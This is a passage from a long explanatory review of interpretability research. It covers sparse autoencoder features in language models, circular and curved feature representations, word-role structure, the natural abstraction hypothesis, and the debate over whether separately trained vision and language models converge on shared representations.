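One of these features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which the feature was active and 98% where it was strongly active. No neuron did anything similar, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature's activation, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and when they fixed it at a high value, the model tended to produce Arabic script. An SAE trained on a second model, which started from different random weights, learned a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the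 first feature. Other features responded to DNA sequences and Hebrew.

Bricken and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to check. To judge a more typical sample, one of them rated learned features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, so the features failed to capture about a fifth of it.

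In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, where both teams worked. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million learned features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

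The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that it fired on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Its strongest activations were nearly all about the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that the name can mislead, because weak activations are more common and so the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

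When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature's direction can affect what the model writes in a way that fits the feature's name. Because the activation was so far above normal, the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does when someone simply mentions the bridge.

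Two features for computer code had more precise effects:

- **Code errors.** One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on other faults, such as division by zero. Turning it up made Claude invent an error message for correct code. When the researchers gave it a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.
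- **Addition.** Another feature fired on functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers turned it up, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

The addition feature was also among the ten most influential features when Claude worked through code that did add numbers. This is better evidence than steering alone that Claude normally uses the feature.

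For 82% of a sample of features in the smallest SAE, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The researchers concluded that the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. But an SAE direction could still combine several interpretable neurons, so this result does not show that the neurons were meaningless.

The largest SAE also lacked features for many things Claude could recall. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. They estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Olah has compared these rare features to dark matter, since they could make up most of the features and still be impossible to observe. However, other features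 can jointly identify a concept that lacks its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Whether the true directions can be recovered

An SAE always returns some list of directions, but they may not be the right ones. Identifiability theory can be used to study whether an SAE can find the right ones, because it deals with when data are enough to determine the hidden variables that produced them. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine this theory with older mathematics about sparse signals. They argue that a trained classifier's activations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, that sparse coding can undo the mixture, and that tests with people can then show whether the recovered variables make sense.

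The linearity of the mixture is surprising because both the world and the network are highly nonlinear. In the preprint *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt and colleagues found that adding a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave roughly its activations for a picture of both, whereas adding the pixels of the two pictures gives a blur. Adding the activations for photographs of a dog and a cat worked in the same way.

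Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, explain how training to classify could produce this. Suppose that the logarithm of each label's true probability is a weighted sum of the hidden variables *z*, apart from a constant that is the same for every label. The last step of a classifier computes its own log-probabilities in the same way, as weighted sums of the activations *h*. If training makes the network's probabilities exactly right, then for any two labels:

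(*u*₁ − *u*₂)·*h* = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)·*z*

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the network's output weights for the two labels, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the true weights. The right side is linear in *z*, so the part of *h* that affects the output must be linear in *z*. The rest of *h* can take any form.

The proof requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are independent combinations of hidden variables that affect the labels. With fewer neurons, the best network is generally nonlinear. Superposition is still possible when the layer has enough neurons, because thousands of hidden variables can affect the labels through a much smaller number of combinations.

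Zhou and Klindt then identify two routes from a linear mixture to the individual variables:

- **One variable per neuron.** This follows if the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are hidden variables, activations cannot be negative, and large activations carry a cost. The proof also assumes that the label comes first and produces the hidden variables, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then writes it.
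- **Sparse recovery.** Here the hidden variables come first and someone labels the result, as with most collections of photographs. At most *k* variables may be active at once, and every set of 2*k* of their directions must be linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others.

The pentagon shows why the second route needs this condition. Any two of its directions are independent, so an observer can always identify the active feature when there is only one. The same guarantee for pairs of active features would require four independent directions, which a plane cannot contain, so features 1 and 3 together could be mistaken for feature 2.

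The first route would produce grandmother cells and the second would produce directions that an SAE might find, so the theory does not favour directions over neurons in general. Recovering the variables can also be hard in practice. Zhou and Klindt tested how well an unsupervised method recovered them from artificial data, with 1 as a perfect score. The method scored about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time and notably worse when more were active, even though a unique answer provably existed.

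The argument makes strong assumptions, including that training reaches the best possible solution and that the input contains all the information about the hidden variables. The conclusion that activations are linear also relies heavily on assuming that the labels depend log-linearly on the hidden variables. The argument applies to the layer just before the output, but Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear directions in the middle of a network, and nobody has established why. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap between the theory and reality to be the assumption that a true set of sparse hidden variables exists, and whether one does may be a philosophical question. Even if such variables exist, they may not be concepts that people have, so Klindt and colleagues include tests with people.

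In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derived predictions that researchers can check without knowing the true features. They proved that the most compact sparse description of a layer is unique if the linear representation hypothesis holds and features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. An SAE that is too small should then recover the most common true features, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones.

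Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes. This contradicts a common impression that features keep splitting as SAEs grow. Such splitting does occur in Claude 3 Sonnet, where one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, as the theory predicts. Their results make it less likely that SAE features are arbitrary, although about 30% did not persist across all the larger sizes.

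### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Although superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, they can also arise in other ways, so finding them does not prove superposition.

One possibility is that the features are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons can have negative activations, and they store one feature as their sum and another as their difference. Both neurons look polysemantic, but the features do not interfere, and rotating the activations would put each feature on its own axis.

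Training can also favor a neuron that combines features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model predicts the next token from four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each of which has its own correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token when A occurs, but the rest of the time it can do no better than split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, although no directions overlap. When Bricken and colleagues trained language models so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition,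 many neurons were still polysemantic.

Different levels of a neuron's activation might also represent different things, which would not be a linear representation. Or the neuron may detect one thing that researchers have not recognised, as Cammarata now believes of the cat-and-car neuron.

Direct evidence for superposition requires showing that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues found some evidence of this in a layer of 512 neurons, where an SAE learned more than 3,600 features that were active at least occasionally. Most of the features they rated were interpretable. But researchers choose how many features an SAE lists, and a longer list can divide the same information more finely. In one of Bricken and colleagues' larger SAEs, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If the model represents these by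 combining a feature for "the" with features for kinds of text, such as mathematics, it may store far fewer features than the SAE lists.

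## The view that representations do not divide into separate concepts

A sparse autoencoder with enough directions could assign a separate direction to every text it was trained on. Some researchers suspect that no finite list of neurons or directions captures what a network represents. Some of them think much of a network's knowledge is not stored as features at all, while others think it is stored as features that take the form of curves, structured combinations or disconnected fragments.

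### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, set out what someone must believe in order to expect a complete list. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was writing about SAEs, but the argument also applies to neurons. It involves three claims:

1. Whatever a network represents, it represents explicitly, as a feature.
2. All or nearly all features are directions in activation space.
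3. Each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

If all three are true, a long enough catalogue would describe the network completely, and someone could check a model's safety by going through its entries. Smith combines explicit storage and linearity as the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but either could be true without the other.

Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue against the claim that everything is a feature. A chess program could contain an explicit rule about how knights move, but something would still have to apply the rule. If that process needed its own rule, the regress would never end, so at some point the system must behave correctly without following a rule. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because of a long search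 through possible continuations, without any variable having to contain the reasons for the choice.

However, AlphaZero's search is ordinary software built around a network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like it inside a language model. The example shows that a system can have tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

Smith accepts that many features are directions but thinks it is speculative to say that nearly all are. SAEs cannot settle the question because they return directions for any layer. A large SAE may also list combinations of features as if they were separate features. For example, a network that stores three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions, but the SAE might list all nine combinations of colour and shape.

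The claim that each direction has one meaning could be false even if the other two were true. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a collection of breeds. A network might use something like the loop counter in a computer program, which has a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the input. Smith found features in small language models that, in one computation, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested a narrower role. These examples weaken the case for a catalogue of human concepts more than the case for a catalogue of parts, because a loop counter is still a separate part.

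### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place would count as two features because they vary roughly independently. A circle cannot be split this way because each coordinate constrains the other. On a circle of radius 1, a point with a horizontal position of 0.6 must have a vertical position of 0.8 or −0.8.

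Researchers grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months.

To test whether the model uses the circle, they gave it questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. They then intervened in three steps:

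1. Fit a linear probe that maps the activations at the day's name to a point on a circle. Day number *α* goes to (cos 2π*α*/7, sin 2π*α*/7), so if Monday is day 0, its point is (1, 0).
2. Replace this point with another day's, such as (−0.90, 0.43) for Thursday. Set the rest of the layer's activations to their average over all the questions, so that they no longer identify the original day.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from the old answer, Wednesday, to the new one, Saturday.

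In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the other day. The model therefore gets the day from the circle, but it might not find the answer by moving around it. GPT-2 has similar circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

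Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of one MLP block, performed most of the addition. Ablating them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The sums lay on several circles unrelated to the calendar. One with a period of 10 gave the last digit, and one with a period of 2 gave whether the sum was odd or even. So researchers can see a circle in a model's activations and still be wrong about what the model computes with it.

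It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the point towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time of day by about a minute at most, while steering equally far along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

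When Gupta and colleagues steered steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's predictions hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. If so, a list of seven days and a direction for time of day would leave out little except the order of the days. But weekdays are already separate categories, so they are a poor test of how models represent continuous quantities.

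### Counting characters along a curve

The length of a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives tokens without character counts. To predict a break, it has to track the length of the current line, compare it with the lengths of earlier lines and allow for the length of the next word.

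A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the character count, but the count does not lie along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Ablating these six dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Substituting in the average from a different count changed whether the model ended the line.

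The curve keeps 150 counts distinguishable in six dimensions. Doing this along one direction would require some enormous activations, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve also makes counts easier to compare. Certain attention heads in effect rotate it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which gives the strongest match when the line is nearly full. With a single direction, comparing a count with the line width would amount to multiplying the two numbers, and the result would grow steadily without marking any point as the end of the line.

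A method related to the SAE divided this curve among ten learned features. One was active at counts of about 35 to 55, and another at about 45 to 65. Most counts activated two features at once.

The sparsity penalty explains why larger SAEs keep dividing a continuous representation into more directions. Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and an SAE has four directions, pointing up, down, left and right. To reconstruct the point halfway between up and right, it must activate both directions at a strength of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41λ. With eight evenly spaced directions, one passes through that point and the penalty there falls to λ. The highest penalty is now 1.08λ, for points halfway between neighbouring directions, and sixteen directions would reduce it to 1.02λ. Adding directions therefore keeps lowering the highest penalty, although the circle has not changed.

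Gurnee and colleagues accept that such a list can be a true description, but they say it carries a "complexity tax". The ten features and their interactions are harder to follow than one curve and a rotation. In this case the curve is also easy to interpret, because it represents the number of characters in a line, which people can name and measure.

Curved features are also consistent with much of the linear picture. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are a sum of many features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. Concepts would still combine by addition, and a finite list could still describe them, but some items on the list would be shapes instead of directions.

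These shapes are hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues could draw the curve because they could count the characters themselves, and they worked out which quantities to look for only after studying learned features. For a concept such as irony, nobody knows what quantity to plot. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed others.

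### Word order and the sum of concepts

Even a complete list of concepts would not show how they fit together. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same activations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), tests a solution that Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each word, called a filler, has one vector, and each position, called a role, has another. The network combines them as follows:

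*E* = *W*(*f*₁⊗*r*₁ + *f*₂⊗*r*₂ + …) + *b*

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. For example, if the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pair CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), while adding the letters' values gives 4 for both.

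McCoy and colleagues trained a model with this structure to imitate another network's activations, then put the imitations into the original network to test whether that network still gave the right output. Ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters did so on at least 99.98% of new lists when each role combined a letter's position from the left and from the right. The method failed when every letter had the same role, as in a plain sum.

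They report similar structure in seven large language models. In one experiment, they edited the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the role of "doctor" to the role of "lawyer", and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Plain sums could still work if every word-role pair had its own concept, such as "cats as subject", but 10,000 words in 20 roles would then require 200,000 vectors, compared with 10,020 for separate words and roles. The imitations also worked for combinations missing from their training data, such as "scientist" as a subject, which suggests that the networks combine words and roles systematically.

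These results are evidence against both the view that representations are a bare list of concepts and the view that they have no separate parts. The parts are ordinary words and grammatical roles. However, the researchers chose the roles in advance and studied tasks with obvious structure, such as arithmetic and logic. A successful imitation also does not show that the network uses exactly those roles, because a richer set of roles can imitate a simpler one.

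### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt about whether ordinary training produces well-organised concepts at all. They suspect that it tends to split one concept into several disconnected mechanisms, which they call fracture. A network might, for example, have one mechanism for counting apples and another for counting bricks. They also suspect that training mixes together things that should be independent, which they call entanglement.

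Proponents of this view take their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's position into a colour. Since positions are the only inputs, researchers can display a neuron's response to every possible input as an image.

One of these evolved networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network of the same design from random weights until its skull looked identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons showed a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network only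 distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other pictures.

A simple rotation, with the same orderly features lying along other directions, is unlikely to explain the disorder in the trained network. The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the principal components of the network's activations and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

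A bigger problem is that learning one picture is very different from learning from a large collection of text. A network that only has to draw one skull gains little from storing the skull's symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, though it might also produce more fragments.

Their evidence from language models is indirect. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Separate counting mechanisms might produce this error, but so could a shared mechanism that received the wrong numbers. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Feucht and colleagues found that the same small group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B added numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which is the opposite of fracture.

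*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also reports results that are hard to reconcile with the claim that training generally fractures representations. Small transformers learned to predict sequences generated by several related processes, and they represented these processes in different subspaces. They tended to do this early in training, even when it made their predictions less accurate. But the experimenters built these sequences from distinct parts, and it is less clear that ordinary text has such parts.

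### What would count against the view

The claim that no finite list of concepts is enough is hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute whatever a list leaves out to tacit knowledge. A list would be strong evidence against the claim if researchers could replace a model's activations with the list's reconstruction of them and lose almost no performance, and if larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) stopped adding to the list. The SAEs that Anthropic trained in 2023 and 2024 did not meet this standard.

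The entries would also have to keep their function in new contexts, as the 28 addition neurons did across four tasks. Addition is an easy case because people already know an algorithm for it. A harder test would be a skill that nobody can reduce to rules, such as judging a chess position. If a modest number of features predicted a network's judgements of unfamiliar positions, and changing those features altered the judgements as expected, there would be much less reason to think the skill was tacit.

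## The view that networks converge on the world's own categories

Some researchers think that if a network's representations divide into concepts, the structure of the world largely determines which ones. A learner that knows something is a tree can infer things about its roots, its leaves and how it will behave in a storm, so any learner that has to predict what happens in a forest has reason to group trees together. If these researchers are right, separately trained networks should develop concepts similar to one another's and to people's.

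### Information that matters far away

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It makes three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters to things far away, whether in space, in time or along a chain of causes.
2. Many different kinds of learner will find and use roughly the same summaries.
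3. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

One of his examples is a gear. It contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. To see why, take two small patches of metal on opposite sides of the gear and measure how far each has moved around the axle:

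*x*₁ = *θ* + *e*₁

*x*₂ = *θ* + *e*₂

Here *θ* is the rotation of the whole gear, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the small, independent jitters of the two patches. Suppose *θ* has a standard deviation of 10 units and each jitter has a standard deviation of 1. Each patch's position then has a variance of 101, and the covariance between them is 100, so their correlation is 0.99. All of this correlation comes from the single number *θ*. Someone who knows *θ* learns nothing about the second patch by looking at the first, because the remaining jitters are independent.

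That number is also easy to find, because averaging any 100 patches gives *θ* with an error of about 0.1. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* builds on this property and defines a good abstraction as information that appears in many places. Redundancy is some reason to expect the second claim to hold, since learners that see different parts of the world can still arrive at the same summary.

Wentworth uses chaos to explain why information about other details does not travel. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay the same. But any small uncertainty about the balls' positions and speeds grows with every collision until they can no longer be predicted. The quantities that stay the same are the ones physicists use to describe a gas.

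### What the theorems establish

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns information that passes along a chain of noisy steps, like a whispered message. It shows that any information that survives indefinitely must be carried by quantities that each step passes on exactly. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner gave a formal proof in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review that also criticised the project's progress and methods. The theorem does not show that the surviving information is small enough to count as a summary. Wentworth at first thought it usually would be, but later accepted that this may not be true in general.

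A simulation gave some support to the claim that the summaries are small. Wentworth generated a random network of variables that influence one another and took two distant regions of 110 variables each. The information connecting them had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. In a summary posted under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader points out that this result does little to test the third claim, since people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

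In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one learner can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They considered two ideal learners that make the same predictions about the same environment but may explain them with different hidden variables. Their conditions for guaranteeing translation correspond to the two properties of the gear's rotation, which accounts for everything the patches have in common and can be inferred from any one patch.

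Suppose these conditions hold exactly. The first learner has a variable *L* that makes the two patches independent once its value is known, and the second has a variable *M* that an observer could work out from either patch alone. For any given value of *L*, the values of *M* worked out from the two patches are then independent, but they must also always match. Independent quantities can always match only if they are constant, so *L* determines *M*, and the second learner's concept is a function of the first's.

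Wentworth and Lorell also proved that the result survives small errors, which matters because, with jitter, no patch reveals the rotation exactly. They showed that no more general conditions would guarantee a translation without further assumptions. Whether "tree" or "justice" meets these conditions is an empirical question, as is whether a trained network resembles an ideal learner closely enough for the theorem to apply.

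### Different people, different abstractions

People have very similar brains, but their concepts vary. Commenters on Wentworth's post mentioned that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. They also mentioned traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge, although it need not exist.

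Wentworth replied that experience and needs affect which abstractions people use, but not which are available. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but there is no natural concept that differs very slightly from snow. As evidence, he pointed out that people can learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among countless similar meanings. He compared this to sorting points on a graph into clusters, where one method might find six clusters and another three, but few would find something in between.

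This reply makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less useful for predicting what a network has learned. If there are many natural abstractions, two learners could each learn some of them and still have little in common. The case for a shared concept is also stronger for some concepts than for others. Another commenter argued that "tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" probably depends a good deal on human social instincts, which have their own evolutionary history.

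### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a related claim about whole representations rather than individual concepts. They proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world.

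They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. And training tends to favour simple solutions, which should stop large networks from using their extra capacity to differ in complicated ways.

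Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so researchers cannot simply compare their activations. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each activation space. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

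score = average over items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ *k*)

Suppose a vision model and a language model each place five items along a line. The vision model puts the wolf at 0, the dog at 1, the cat at 3, the car at 7 and the bus at 8. The language model puts the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the wolf at 3, the car at 8 and the bus at 10.

| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared when *k* = 1 | Shared when *k* = 2 |
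|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 0 | 2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Car | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 | 1 |

The score is 0.6 (3/5) with one neighbour and 0.8 (8/10) with two. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but they disagree about which animals are most alike. The larger neighbourhood hides most of that disagreement. It also raises the score expected by chance. Two unrelated models would average *k*/(*n* − 1) with *k* neighbours and *n* items, which here is 0.25 with one neighbour and 0.5 with two.

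Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and full agreement was noise or a sign of major differences.

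### Matching neurons and translating without a dictionary

Networks can also be similar in ways that a neighbour score does not measure. When Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched the neurons of separately trained image classifiers in 2015, they found counterparts for some neurons but not for others. In some cases a small group of neurons in one network corresponded to a group in another, even though their individual neurons did not match. The groups covered the same part of activation space but divided it along different axes. This suggests that networks may share directions more reliably than neurons. But these networks were too alike in design and training to show whether the world alone would produce the same features.

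If two activation spaces have the same shape, it should be possible to align them without knowing which points correspond. Researchers had earlier done this with word vectors, finding a rotation that matched the words of two languages without any translated pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models that turn whole texts into vectors. They trained a translator to convert one model's vectors into ones that resembled another model's, and to recover the originals when translating back. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction.

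This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a neighbour score of 0.16, because the translator had no pairs to learn from. But it compares only text models, which learn from much the same kinds of writing. Translating between pictures and text is harder, and Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that successes have come from restricted settings, such as collections with 100 classes of object.

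### Why pictures and text might lead to the same place

Huh and colleagues proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. In this world, events occur in sequence, and every kind of sensor records each event in its own way without losing anything. The networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best solution makes the similarity of two observations equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

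log [*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

If surfboards and beaches occur together five times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is log 5, or about 1.6. The figure is the same for photographs and words, because both record the same events. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities.

Real sensors lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that no picture expresses a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that models trained on different kinds of data can match only as far as the data overlap. In line with this, they found that longer, more detailed captions gave higher scores.

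*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a similar result for a family of models that learn by giving similar representations to paired inputs. If the picture pairs and the text pairs link the same states of the world, models trained separately on each learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The choice of pairs matters because a model learns what the paired inputs share. Two captions by different people share only the scene they describe, so the model learns about the scene. Two fragments of one caption also share its wording, so the model may use some of its dimensions to represent wording, which photographs don't contain.

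They tested this by training a text model with 109 million parameters on pairs of texts that described the same web image. On the Wikipedia pictures, it scored 0.184 when compared with a vision model, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. Training on about 22 million samples was enough to match a next-word prediction model trained on 900 million.

The theorem helps explain convergence but doesn't show that it is inevitable, because it assumes a finite world in which every observation fully determines what is going on, and no caption does that. Much of the agreement in the experiment came from giving the model information about which texts belonged together. People had also chosen what to photograph and what to mention in the text, so the data already reflected their sense of what matters in a scene.

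### How much of the agreement is real

Several groups retested the Platonic hypothesis in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations have nothing in common. Measures that compare all the activations at once give higher scores to wider layers, because more dimensions produce more accidental correlations when the number of samples is limited. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more pairs mean more chances of a high score by accident.

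Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recalculating the best score many times, and counting only the part of the original score that exceeds the shuffled scores. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used overall measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they represent as close to each other, but not in the layout of the whole space.

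In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that this division is misplaced. They connected all the items in each model's space with links of the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. In the five-item case, the vision model's links are wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–car and car–bus. The language model's are dog–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–car and car–bus, so the models share two of four. This measure covers the whole space, and it also rose with model size after the correction for chance.

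Agreement between models weakened when You and colleagues also required the distances to shared neighbours to match. At one setting, a shared neighbour whose distance differed by 10% between the models kept only 39% of its credit, and the average score fell to 39% of its original value. This standard is strict, so the fall alone is only weak evidence against convergence. Larger models also lost much of their advantage as the standard became stricter, which is a bigger problem for the hypothesis because convergence should bring distances closer together too.

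Koepke and colleagues tested how agreement between vision and language models changes when there are more items to choose from. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. With ten neighbours, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the fall.

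The score did hold steady when the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 per item in a collection of 15 million. So the models agree on broad categories but organise the items within them differently. Captions of up to 500 words did not close the gap, because extra detail stopped helping at between 100 and 250 words.

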